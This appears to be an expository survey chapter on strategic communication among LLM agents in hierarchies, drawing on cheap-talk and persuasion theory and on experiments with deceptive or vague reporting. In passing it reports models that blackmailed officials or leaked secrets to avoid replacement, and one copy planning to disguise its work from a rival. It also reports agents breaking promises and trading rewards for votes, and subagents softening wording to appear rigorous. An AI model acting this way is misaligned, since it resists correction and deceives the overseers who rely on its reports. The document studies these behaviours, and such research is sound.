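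The writer's first draft used about as many hedging words, such as "may" and "could", as the other team's report. After the manager sent a draft back, the typical revision kept 88% of the text and added about two hedging words per 1,000 words. The writer mostly softened its claims rather than rethinking them. In the 11 teams whose manager could send drafts back but never did, the reports were no worse than those from teams whose manager lacked that power.

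Some of the softer wording that the judges treated as padding may have been justified. A few of the laptops had only five customer reviews, so "may" was a fair way to describe the evidence. RI-Bench counts the loss of such qualifications as a failure, while these judges may have rewarded it. Agachan and colleagues did not check which hedges the evidence justified.

Agachan and colleagues conclude that letting a manager return work helps when the manager can verify the work and does harm when it can only give an opinion. The experiment supports the harm better than the benefit, because 85 of the 86 reports stated every listed specification correctly and the managers had almost no factual errors to catch. They recommend that a failed check, not the manager's general impression, should trigger a revision. "The installer test still fails on Windows, and the log is attached" gives a subagent a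 specific fault to find, whereas a subagent can meet a request for a more rigorous report by adding "may" to a few sentences.

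## Communication between agents whose interests differ

Most of the agents described so far had no reason to favor a different decision from the one their senior agent favored. A team lead whose score depends on shipping today has a reason to favor shipping even when the senior agent would prefer to wait. The senior agent must then consider that the team lead might have sent the same positive report if the facts had been worse, and it may doubt the report even when it is true.

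Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not directly lower the sender's payoff, it binds nobody, and the receiver cannot check it directly. Much of what subagents write in their reports is cheap talk. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyzed how much a well-informed but biased sender can tell a receiver who knows about the bias. They found that the sender can credibly indicate a range in which the truth lies, and that messages can be more informative when their interests are closer.

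### The game

Suppose the top agent can release the new version to any share of the customers. The right share, ω, is the fraction of customers whose computers can run it safely. The team lead knows ω from the tests, while the top agent knows only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The team lead sends a message, and the top agent then chooses a, the share of customers who get the new version.

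The top agent wants a to equal ω. The team lead's score also depends on how many customers get the new version, so it would like a to equal ω + b, where b is the sender bias. Each agent loses more the further a is from the value it prefers:

top agent's payoff = −(a − ω)²

team lead's payoff = −(a − ω − b)².

Both agents know these rules and the size of b. Neither agent's payoff depends directly on the message, so lying does not in itself lower the sender's payoff.

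### Why exact honesty unravels

Suppose b is 0.12 and the right share is 0.50. If the top agent believed every number it received, the team lead would report 0.62 and get the release it wanted. A top agent that expects this will subtract 0.12 from every report. But then the team lead does better by reporting 0.74, and the top agent has to subtract 0.24. Each correction gives the team lead a reason to exaggerate more.

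An equilibrium in this game is a way of writing messages and a way of reading them such that neither agent would gain by changing its part alone. Exact honesty is not an equilibrium for any positive b.

A biased sender can still be honest if the possible true values are far enough apart. Wolitzky (2024) gives an example in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, where the only possible values are 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. A sender with a bias of 3/16 wants the receiver's action to be 3/16 above the true value. When the true value is 0, this sender gains by claiming 1/4, because the resulting action is only 1/16 away from the one it wants, instead of 3/16. With a bias below 1/8, the same lie would leave the action further from the one the sender wants than the truth would, so the sender would do best to tell the truth. A small bias may therefore do less harm to a report on a yes-or-no question, such as whether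 the program starts on Windows, than to an estimate that the sender can change by any amount.

### Why vague messages survive

When messages are vague, the sender can only tell the truth or a large lie. Suppose the top agent treats each message only as a claim about which of several intervals contains ω. Two neighbouring intervals, with lengths ℓⱼ and ℓⱼ₊₁, meet at a boundary t. Since all values are equally likely, the top agent responds to each interval by choosing its midpoint, t − ℓⱼ/2 for the lower one and t + ℓⱼ₊₁/2 for the upper one.

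A team lead that observes exactly t wants the action t + b. It has to be indifferent between the two midpoints, because if it preferred one of them, so would a team lead just across the boundary, which would then misreport. So t + b must lie halfway between them:

t + b = t + (ℓⱼ₊₁ − ℓⱼ)/4, which gives ℓⱼ₊₁ = ℓⱼ + 4b.

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. The lengths of N intervals have to add up to 1, so

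Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1.

The lowest interval needs a positive length, which requires 2bN(N − 1) to be less than 1. The largest N that satisfies this is

⌈−1/2 + 1/2·√(1 + 2/b)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

For b = 0.12 the expression inside the brackets is about 1.6, so at most two intervals are possible. The lower one has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26 and the upper one 0.74. The top agent chooses 0.13 when it hears "low" and 0.63 when it hears "high". A team lead at the boundary of 0.26 wants 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both actions, so it is indifferent between the two messages. A team lead at 0.20 wants 0.32 and would like to exaggerate a little, but saying "high" would lead to 0.63, which is further from 0.32 than 0.13 is, so it truthfully says "low". A team lead at 0.30 wants 0.42, which is closer to 0.63, so it also tells the truth and says "high".

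| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Boundaries between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None |

The intervals are narrow at the bottom of the scale and wide at the top, because a sender that wants a large release is more believable when it reports a low value. With a bias of 0.25 or more, only one interval remains, so the message conveys no information.

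In the two-interval case, the message carries about 0.83 bits, and a longer report would not carry more. The team lead has the exact value of ω and enough room to report it, so the information loss comes entirely from the conflict of interest.

Less informative equilibria also exist. In the least informative one, which economists call babbling, the top agent ignores the team lead's messages, so the team lead has no reason to make them informative, and the top agent is therefore right to ignore them. Under the game's assumptions, both agents would prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals if they had to choose before the team lead learned ω, but they are not guaranteed to reach it.

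### Binding the sender

This also hurts the team lead, whose average penalty equals the top agent's average squared error plus b². With b = 0.12, the penalty is 0.050 with two intervals, but it would be only 0.014 if the top agent always learned the truth. The team lead would therefore gain by binding itself to honesty before it saw the test results, but once it saw them, it would want to break the commitment.

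*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies senders that commit in advance to a way of gathering evidence and cannot distort or conceal the result. In its main example, a prosecutor wants every defendant convicted, 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If the prosecutor could only assert guilt or innocence, he would call every defendant guilty, so the judge would learn nothing and acquit them all.

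With commitment, the prosecutor chooses an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows how the investigation works, but an incriminating result means a 50% chance of guilt, so she convicts all 60. She decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone, so only the prosecutor benefits.

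Language models usually write their reports after seeing the evidence, so cheap talk is the closer description. A builder can create something like commitment by having the software forward test results to the top agent automatically. Even then, a team lead that chooses which tests to run could use the prosecutor's method by picking tests that a faulty version often passes.

### Rankings and second opinions

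A receiver can sometimes learn more by asking a different question. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and wants to sell either one to a buyer who will take at most one. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better. Comparing the goods raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and benefits both sides, even though the seller's praise of a single good would be uninformative. Likewise, a subagent that earns credit when any of its patches goes into the program may be unreliable about whether a patch is good enough but still useful for identifying the best one. This approach relies on the sender being indifferent between the options, and it is unclear how well it works when the sender slightly prefers one.

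Consulting two biased senders can also help. If their reports differ, the receiver can choose something both senders dislike, such as postponing a release. Each sender then has a reason to tell the truth as long as it expects the other to. But two copies of one model with the same reward might exaggerate by the same amount, and the receiver could mistake their agreement for confirmation.

### People reveal more than the theory predicts

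In experiments with people, less information gets through as interests diverge, as the theory predicts, but senders do not restrict themselves to intervals. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (Cai and Wang, 2006) found that senders' messages were more informative than the most informative equilibrium allows, and that receivers relied on them more than they would in that equilibrium.

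According to *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025), senders typically add something to the true value when they report it. Most earlier experiments had allowed only numeric messages, which make it awkward to be vague, so Minozzi and Woon let some of their 74 participants type whatever they liked. The true value lay between −100 and 100, and the sender wanted the receiver to choose a number 40 or 80 above it. In theory, the sender can convey only whether the value is below −80 when the difference is 40, and nothing when it is 80.

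Messages were more informative in free text than as numbers. The correlation between the true value and the receiver's choice was 0.64 with typed messages and 0.47 with numerical ones. The comparison includes only three sessions of each kind, but it does not support the idea that numerical messages cause the excess openness.

One possible reason is that lying has a downside for the sender, such as discomfort or the risk of discovery. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) points out that most theory covers two extremes: cheap talk, where lying has no downside, and verifiable disclosure, where the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. If lying is possible but has a downside, senders whose private information has a low value can reveal it through their messages, while those with high values all send the same message.

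### Eight language models as biased senders

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, had language models play the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game. The prompt stated both players' goals, the bias, and ω to six decimal places, and asked for one short message to the receiver. The researchers used five levels of bias and 200 values of ω. They compared a neutral prompt with one that told the model to maximise its own payoff and one that stressed accurate and honest communication. They planned to collect 12,000 messages from four models, then extended the run to 39,569 messages from eight models.

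They measured information by sorting the true values, and the actions that the messages led to, into 20 equal ranges. A score of 1 means the action always reveals the range of the true value, and 0 means it reveals nothing. The averages below leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.

| Bias | Most informative equilibrium | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
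| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Like people, the models revealed less as the bias grew but always far more than the equilibrium allows. Most messages were the true value plus the bias (ω + b). At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reported numbers were within 0.002 of this sum. This rule loses no information if the sender follows it exactly, so the lower scores at larger biases suggest that some messages departed from it. The scale's upper limit of 1 may explain some of these departures, because with a bias of 0.12 the rule gives a number above the limit whenever ω is above 0.88.

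### Is adding the bias honest?

Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, distinguishes lying, which depends on a message's accepted meaning, from deception, which depends on how the receiver interprets the message. A lie may therefore deceive no one, and a sender can deceive without lying.

Suppose the right share is 0.50 and the team lead writes "0.62". If this means that 0.62 is the right share, it is false. A top agent that knows the team lead always adds 0.12 can subtract it to recover the right share. One that believes the number will release the program to an extra 12% of the customers, whose computers cannot run it safely.

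The number might also be a request, "please choose 0.62", which would accurately state what the team lead wants. The models usually sent only a number, and the prompt had not asked them to state the true value, so their messages fit both readings. Asking the sender to complete the sentence "The true value is" would help distinguish the two readings.

Emphasising honesty instead of the sender's payoff had a negligible effect on how much information the messages carried. That alone is weak evidence about honesty, since a receiver who can predict the exaggeration learns as much from 0.62 as from an honest 0.50. But at the smallest bias, the messages matched the true value plus the bias (ω + b) almost perfectly, apparently under all three prompts, so the models seem to have added the bias even when the prompt stressed honesty. If their training gives them something like an aversion to lying,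 it was too weak to prevent this, or they did not treat the number as a claim about the truth.

The receiver of these messages was a decoder, not a language model. The decoder was a statistical formula that Hasani Balyani and colleagues fitted to each sender's messages and the true values behind them. This gave it the equivalent of a long, fully checked record of the sender's reports, from which it could learn to subtract the bias. A senior agent that gets a first report from a new subagent has no such record and may not know what the subagent gains from a decision. Even with a record, the senior agent might not adjust for the bias, just as the Qwen model could identify the more reliable of two sources but did not favour it.

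Because the decoder learned to correct the exaggeration, a sender that added its bias did no better than one that told the exact truth. A sender that used the equilibrium intervals would have done worse, with an average penalty of 0.050 instead of 0.014 at the largest bias. The models' openness is therefore not evidence that they would stay open if vagueness helped them. A better test would send the messages to language models, tell only some of them about the sender's bias, and compare how far the two groups' decisions move towards what the sender wants.

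### Stating the intervals when prompted

The models might have revealed so much because they could not work out the equilibrium. To check this, the researchers reran the game and told the senders how many intervals make up the equilibrium. They then searched the messages for the correct interval boundaries, a method they adopted after finding that their original decoder misread such messages.

Four of the eight models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84–99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65–80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20–64%. The other four models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost never stated one.

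The reasoning models may have recalled the formula instead of deriving it, since it is standard in economics and probably appears in their training data. As a further check, the researchers told the senders that there were two more intervals than the bias permits. Gemini 3.5 Flash still stated a correct interval in 9–35% of its messages, which suggests that it was calculating. GPT-5.5 did so in at most 2% of its messages and often sent only a label such as "Interval 9", so its earlier success could have come from either calculation or memory.

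So at least some models can be exactly as vague as the theoretical equilibrium requires, although none of them played the equilibrium without the hint. Misunderstanding the game probably doesn't explain this in the reasoning models, which correctly stated both players' preferred actions in 41 of 45 checks. Builders should not rely on an agent to stay this open when it gains from vagueness, because it might start using this ability if it is instructed to or if its training rewards depend on the receiver's decisions.

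### Cheap talk in repeated games

Agents can also use cheap talk to announce what they intend to do. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lorè and Heydari, 2026) studies this in the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player gains if the other cooperates, so both have a reason to promise cooperation whether or not they intend to cooperate. In a single round, such a promise should therefore have no effect on the other player's choice. Over many rounds, however, players can reward kept promises and punish broken ones.

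In each game, two copies of a model played ten rounds without knowing the number in advance. In half the games, they exchanged one-sentence messages before each move, and were told that the messages were non-binding and that they should be cautious. The study covered four small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and six descriptions of the situation, such as business or teamwork, with 100 games for every combination.

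Lorè and Heydari measured how far the average cooperation rate in each round strayed from a smooth curve. Messages made cooperation significantly steadier in 17 of the 24 combinations of model and description, and significantly less steady in none. Single-word messages made it steadier in 13. But in networks of 50 agents, cooperation was less steady with single-word messages than with no messages for two of the models.

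A second study, *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), followed individual agents, because an average can look steady even if every agent keeps changing its move. It used the same models and descriptions in 19,200 pairs of agents, and added three games with less conflict between the players. In one of these, Harmony, a player does better by cooperating, whatever the other player does.

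Agents changed their move between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Messages significantly reduced switching in 71 of 96 combinations and increased it in five. In all five, the game was described as a social or team situation. Agents also cooperated more and earned more with messages. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rose from 59% to 82% of moves.

Most of the improvement came from Qwen and Granite. Without messages, 91.5% of the Qwen agents and 83.2% of the Granite agents changed their move after every round, even in Harmony, where they had nothing to gain by it. Messages lowered switching by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for Granite, but by only 15 for Gemma and 8 for Falcon. Qwen and Granite may simply have tended not to repeat their last answer, but Lorè and colleagues did not test this explanation. The average reduction was also about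 as large in Harmony (44 points) as in the prisoner's dilemma (46 points). If messages worked mainly by settling conflicts, the reduction should have been larger in the prisoner's dilemma, where the agents' interests conflict.

Steadiness also has little to do with truthfulness. An agent that promises to cooperate in every round but always defects would count as perfectly steady.

### Does it matter what the messages say?

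To test whether the content of messages mattered, Lorè and colleagues replayed moves from games with messages. They kept the history fixed and replaced only the latest message, for example with irrelevant text that began "The sky is blue. Grass is green." They used the model's probabilities for each move to calculate how likely it was to switch moves between rounds. The table shows by how many percentage points each text reduced that likelihood compared with no text. Negative numbers mean more switching.

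| Text shown before the move | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Irrelevant text, labelled as unrelated | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| The same irrelevant text, presented as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

When the text appeared to come from the partner, all four models played more steadily with a real message than with an irrelevant one. But much of that difference arose because irrelevant messages from a partner made play less steady. When the prompt labelled the irrelevant text as unrelated, the real message had a clear advantage only with Qwen. With Falcon, remarks about the sky and grass worked about as well as the partner's message.

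The latest message also explains little of the total effect. Granite's switching fell by 74 points over whole games, but its partner's latest message made almost no difference in the replays. The benefit probably built up through earlier messages, Granite's own announcements, or the steadier history that these produced. The replays cannot separate these causes because they started from games that messages had already made steadier.

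In a further test, the researchers combined the partner's last move with a message announcing either a mutually beneficial aim or a selfish one. After a cooperative move, the selfish message led to more switching than the mutually beneficial one in all four models. After an uncooperative move, it led to less switching in three models and made almost no difference in Falcon. The agents seem to have interpreted the message in light of the partner's last move, and they generally switched less when the two were consistent.

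## Self-interested intermediaries in a hierarchy

In many teams, the agent that runs the tests reports to the agent that decides through an intermediary. Suppose a subagent learns what share of customers can safely run a new version and tells the team lead, which then tells the top agent. The subagent and the team lead may both want a larger release than the top agent does. The top agent then has to allow for both agents' aims, and the subagent has to consider what the team lead will do with its report.

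*Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) extends Crawford and Sobel's game to chains like this one. Only the first agent knows the truth, each later agent hears only the message from the agent before it, and all of them care about the final action.

### When a biased team lead passes the message on

A subagent with a bias of 0.12 that talks directly to the top agent can credibly say only "low" (a right share below 0.26) or "high", and the top agent then chooses 0.13 or 0.63. If a team lead relays the message instead and hears "low", it expects the right share to be 0.13 on average, so it wants an action of 0.13 plus its own bias. Passing on "low" leads to 0.13 and saying "high" leads to 0.63, so passing on "low" is the better choice as long as the team lead's bias is at most 0.25, half the distance between the two actions.

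A team lead with a bias of 0.2 would therefore relay both messages faithfully, even though it is more biased than the subagent. If it had seen the test results itself, it could have credibly said "low" only for shares below 0.10. Relaying honestly is easier because the team lead knows only the interval, so any lie it tells must be a large one.

This reasoning applies to pure-strategy equilibria, in which an agent always responds to a given message in the same way. Ambrus and colleagues prove that intermediaries cannot improve communication in such equilibria and that their order makes no difference. Every intermediary, whatever its position, has to prefer the action that each message leads to over the alternatives. Strategic losses therefore do not build up along a chain as copying errors do. Ten team leads, each with a bias of 0.2, can pass messages up without losing any information, while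 a single one with a bias of 0.3 would turn every "low" into "high" and leave the top agent with no information.

How intermediaries are arranged can matter more than how many there are. The *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (2011) gives an example in which the sender has a bias of 0.1 and two intermediaries each have a bias of 0.8. Either intermediary would block the message in a chain, but the message can get through if the sender talks to both and each reports separately to the receiver. The receiver can discourage lies by responding to conflicting reports with an action that both intermediaries dislike, which is 0 in this example, just as it can when consulting two biased senders.

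### How noise can help

An agent can also use a mixed strategy, choosing at random between messages. Intermediaries can then improve communication, and their order can matter.

Suppose the subagent has a bias of 0.3 and the team lead a bias of −0.1, so the team lead wants a slightly smaller release than the top agent. The subagent could not convey anything to the top agent directly. For example, if the top agent took "low" to mean a share below 0.2, it would choose 0.1 on hearing "low" and 0.6 on hearing "high". A subagent that saw a share just below 0.2 would want almost 0.5, which is closer to 0.6 than to 0.1, so it would say "high".

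The formulas in the appendix give an equilibrium in which the team lead always passes on "low" but changes "high" to "low" 37.5% of the time. In 100 cases, the right share is below 0.2 in 20 and above it in 80. The top agent hears "low" in the first 20 cases and in 30 of the others. The average right share over these 50 cases is

(20 × 0.1 + 30 × 0.6)/50 = 0.4,

so the top agent chooses 0.4 on hearing "low" and 0.6 on hearing "high". A subagent that sees exactly 0.2 wants 0.5 and is indifferent between the two, so it has no reason to lie about any share above or below 0.2. The team lead's random changes make it less costly for the subagent to admit a low value.

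The gain is small. The top agent's average squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.073, and the final message carries only about 0.24 bits of information about the right share. The equilibrium also seems fragile, because a team lead that is indifferent between passing on "high" and changing it has no reason to change it exactly 37.5% of the time. Ambrus and colleagues reply that the team lead need not randomize if its bias varies slightly and the others do not know its exact value. A team lead with a low bias will change the message and one with a higher bias will pass it on, so the choice looks random to the others.

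Mechtenberg and Münster (2012), in *A strategic mediator who is biased in the same direction*, show that uncertainty of this kind can help even if the mediator is biased in the same direction as the sender and more strongly. In their game, the truth is 0, 1, 2 or 3. Suppose the sender wants an action 0.55 too high, and the mediator is honest 80% of the time but otherwise wants an action 1 too high. Talking directly, the sender can at best distinguish 0 from the other values, with an average squared error of 0.5. The mediator lowers the error to about 0.27. A sender that sees 0 no longer claims 1, because the mediator might exaggerate the claim further and produce an action that is too high even for the sender.

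Noise can make people more informative too. *Mediated Talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment with payoffs under which direct messages should convey nothing. Senders who talked directly mostly ended up sending the same message whatever the truth was. When a neutral mediator sometimes altered the messages, senders most often sent different messages for different facts. Software could alter messages between agents in the same way, but this would help only with senders as guarded as the theory predicts. The language models that played Crawford and Sobel's game revealed almost everything, so noise would probably have destroyed more information than it brought out.

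### Committing to a filter

The order of the agents matters more when they commit in advance to how they will report, as in the persuasion model with the prosecutor and the judge. *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* (Mahzoon, 2022) extends that model to a chain in which each agent chooses a rule for filtering what it receives. An agent knows the rules of those below it and can hide information but not add any. Mahzoon proves that every equilibrium has the same outcome as one in which only the first agent hides anything. The others still affect the outcome, because the first agent has to choose a rule that leaves none of them wanting to hide more.

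Suppose 70 of every 100 versions are safe, and the top agent releases a version if it is at least as likely to be safe as unsafe. A tester that wants every version held back and reports directly to the top agent is in the prosecutor's position. It can flag all 30 unsafe versions and 30 safe ones, and the top agent then decides only 70 of the 100 cases correctly.

Suppose a deputy sits between the tester and the top agent, and it prefers to release any version with more than a 25% chance of being safe. It would suppress flags that are wrong half the time, so the tester has to make them more reliable. The tester's best rule is then to flag the 30 unsafe versions and only 10 safe ones, which lets the top agent decide 90 cases correctly. The deputy helps because its bias runs against the tester's aim. A more biased deputy would force the tester to reveal even more, provided the deputy still preferred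 to hold back a version that was certain to be unsafe.

If the two agents swap places, no information reaches the top agent. The agent that is keen to release now sees the test results first, and it knows that the one above it will hide information until flags are wrong half the time. It therefore reveals nothing, and the top agent releases everything. This is why Mahzoon stresses the choice of vice president, the last intermediary before the top. With two possible facts and two possible decisions, the preferences and positions of a few pivotal agents determine what information reaches the top, however long the chain is. If every agent wants to release versions it knows to be safe and hold back those it knows to be unsafe, the top agent learns everything, even if the agents differ in how cautious they are when unsure.

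*Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators* (Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy, 2022) shows that one intermediary, or mediator, can never improve the sender's best result, but a second can undo the harm done by the first. In one example, two states are equally likely and the sender wants the receiver to know which is true. The first mediator on its own would blur the message, leaving the receiver to believe that one particular state is either 25% likely or certain. The second mediator gains nothing when the receiver holds the 25% belief, so it would blur such a message further. Both mediators then do best by passing on the whole truth.

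These results, like the prosecutor's case, apply best where a builder fixes the reporting rules beforehand. For example, the builder could write software that forwards a tester's flag only if the tester attaches a log of the failure.

### Do agent teams have conflicting interests?

All of these models assume that the agents have different goals. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that builders should plan for such differences. In a principal–agent problem, one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) that knows more about the work and may have other goals.

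The argument starts from two premises. Subagents have information that the senior agent does not automatically get, such as tool results and their own reasoning. Making all of it visible would be burdensome, because the senior agent would have to read every step of every subagent's work, which may not fit in its context window. The senior agent therefore does not observe some of what its subagents know and do.

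The experiments on delegation and handoffs support both premises. But Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that hidden information is harmless if the subagents report truthfully and their incentives match the senior agent's. Their argument therefore also requires that subagents can have goals that conflict with the senior agent's. They cite simulations in which models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. These simulations show that a model can act against the people it works for, but not how often a subagent's goals conflict with those of the agent that assigned its work.

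If such conflicts exist, economists already have names and remedies for the risks. Moral hazard means that an agent takes hidden actions after it gets the job, and adverse selection means that it hides what kind of agent it is to get the job. Principals respond with audits, screening and rewards for good outcomes. It is less clear how to apply these remedies to language models, since Rauba and colleagues note that a contract is ill-defined here. They also argue that models fit theories of rational choice better than people do, because developers train them to optimise an objective. The models' openness in the cheap-talk experiment is evidence against this, since a model's training objective may differ from the payoff in its prompt.

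A team may also consist of copies of one model with one goal, in which case there may be no conflict of interest. If the sender's bias is zero, complete honesty is an equilibrium, and the remaining losses come from omissions, errors and misunderstandings. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) distinguishes between principal–agent theory, which describes hidden actions and diverging interests, and research on multi-agent systems, which shows agents duplicating work, contradicting one another and corrupting shared data. Agents can fail in these last three ways without a conflict of interest.

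But copies of a model can have different goals despite sharing their training. The same instruction, "maximise your own earnings", gives each copy a different goal. In Anthropic's programming test, one of three copies of a model planned to disguise its work from a rival copy. If the team lead's score depends on shipping today and the top agent's does not, their interests differ even if both run on the same model. The objection therefore holds only for teams whose instructions and training rewards all refer to the shared result.

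### Would layers of AI managers behave like a bureaucracy?

Hierarchies might also create conflicts that did not exist at first. Raemon's forum essay *Recursive Middle Manager Hell* argues that this happens in companies. The chief executive sees whether the company makes money, and the workers see whether the product gets made. Managers in between have neither check, so their superiors judge them by rough signs of progress. Managers who are good at producing these signs get promoted and then promote people like themselves. With three layers of middle management, some managers never talk to anyone who deals directly with a real-world problem. Raemon expects each layer to make the others worse, so that the organisation becomes more deceptive as it grows.

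*Recursive Middle Manager Hell: AI Edition* (2023) conjectures that long chains of AI systems would develop similar distortions. One example is hiring, where applicants use AI to write their letters and companies use AI to screen them.

This differs from the result of Ambrus and colleagues because their agents' biases are fixed. In their model, adding a moderately biased team lead does no harm, whereas Raemon expects more layers to increase the biases themselves. Raemon offers only a handful of anecdotes as evidence and calls the arguments "pretty abstract and handwavy", and the sequel raises the question of which assumptions would hold for AI. Agents do not normally have careers or hire their colleagues, but developers choose and train them, and rewarding manager agents for reports that look good to the agent above could produce the same effect.

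### The Hierarchical Game

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, tested how agents behave when a hierarchy gives them separate interests. In each of 20 rounds, five agents receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pool. The software multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally. An agent that contributes cᵢ tokens therefore ends the round with

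20 − cᵢ + 0.32 × (total contributions).

Each contributed token returns 0.32 to the agent that gave it, so an agent earns most by contributing nothing. But if all five agents contribute nothing, each has 20 tokens, compared with 32 if they all contribute everything. The prompt tells every agent to maximise its own earnings.

Twelve experiments added institutions such as messages, mixed groups of models, a manager, a salary for the manager, secret punishment and elections. The manager sees every contribution and can fine or reward the others. The table gives results for groups of five copies of the same model. The first column of figures shows how often agents contributed anything without messages or a manager. The next two show how many private deals, mostly rewards for votes, agents offered per 100 turns, where a turn is one agent's part in one round. The last two show how often agents broke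 a promise about their contribution.

| Model | Contributed | Deals, unpaid manager | Deals, paid manager | Broken promises, public punishment | Broken promises, anonymous punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 20.0 | 23.8 | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 0 | 0 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 0 | 7.2 | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 0 | 4.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
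| Grok 3 | 16% | 0 | 1.4 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 12.0 | 26.0 | 21.4% | 21.7% |

Five copies of Qwen never contributed anything, so running on the same model did not give them a common interest. Claude agents always contributed, but they gave only half their tokens on average until they could send public messages, and then they gave all of them. Across all six models, public messages raised the share of turns with a contribution from 59% to 92%, while private messages alone raised it to only 70%.

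With a manager, Grok agents contributed on every turn. Qwen agents contributed on 56–76% of turns but still broke 13–33% of their promises. Punishing low contributions apparently changed what they did more than what they said. In mixed groups with an elected manager, Qwen agents contributed on every turn. When the researchers removed the manager, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mix that included Qwen.

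Paying the manager five extra tokens per round gave agents a reason to want the job. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok then began offering private deals, and Qwen offered more than twice as many as before. Of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from vote to reward, agents kept 18%, voters broke 39% and managers broke 33%. Groups of copies of the same model never voted out a manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 of 48, partly because the challengers split the vote.

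The small differences in the table are not reliable. Each condition had five games, so Grok's rate of 1.4 deals per 100 turns is about seven offers in total. Gemini's 96% for contributions comes from one experiment, and another experiment with nominally the same conditions found 55.5%. A rise in broken promises from 0% to 2% could easily be chance, but the gap between Qwen and the other models is much harder to attribute to chance.

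The instructions also encouraged the deals, since the models were told to maximise their earnings and a salary makes winning the election more profitable. The game therefore shows that several models respond to the rewards attached to a role, but not that they would seek power without that instruction. It also provides little evidence about what an intermediary passes upwards or downwards, because its managers see all contributions and report to no one.

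### Pressure that shows in the budget

In *Language–Action Decoupling*, Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026) simulated a trading firm in which a founder writes to a manager that supervises two traders. Each trader receives a private market signal that is right 70% of the time, decides whether to share it with the other trader, takes a position, and reports that position to the manager. The manager sees only the reports. Llama-3.3-70B played every role.

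In the main version, the manager reviewed the traders in writing and divided 2.0 units of capital between them. The researchers gave the founder one of five directives, which the manager and traders never saw. They did 12 runs of ten rounds for each directive. The table shows the average difference between the two traders' shares.

| Founder's directive, in brief | Average gap | 95% confidence interval |
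|---|---|---|
| 0: Run things steadily; it doesn't matter which trader is ahead | 0.54 | 0.36–0.72 |
| 1: Returns are behind; show steady progress | 0.56 | 0.45–0.67 |
| 2: Capital follows performance | 0.71 | 0.56–0.86 |
| 3: The weakest trader should know where they stand | 1.09 | 0.91–1.28 |
| 4: Whoever is last loses capital every round | 0.74 | 0.54–0.97 |

The average gap was 0.55 under the two milder directives and 0.85 under the other three. At a gap of 0.85, one trader receives about 1.43 units and the other 0.57. Phrases threatening a loss of capital appeared in 32% of the founder's private statements but in only 0.3% of the manager's messages to the traders, and that share stayed below 1% at every level of pressure. Someone who searched the manager's messages for threats could therefore have missed that the founder's demands were changing the traders' budgets.

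The size of the effect is uncertain. The difference between the two groups of directives was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.44, but Zhang and colleagues chose this grouping after the study. Without directive 3, the difference falls to 0.18, and their two statistical checks give conflicting results on whether chance could explain it. The harshest directive also had a much smaller effect than directive 3, so the effect did not grow steadily with pressure.

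The search for threats was also crude, because it relied on a fixed list of phrases that nobody had checked against human judgement. A similar list for dismissals missed three threats that the researchers noticed themselves. The founder's prompt contained some of the threatening language, so the contrast between 32% and 0.3% partly reflects what each agent had read.

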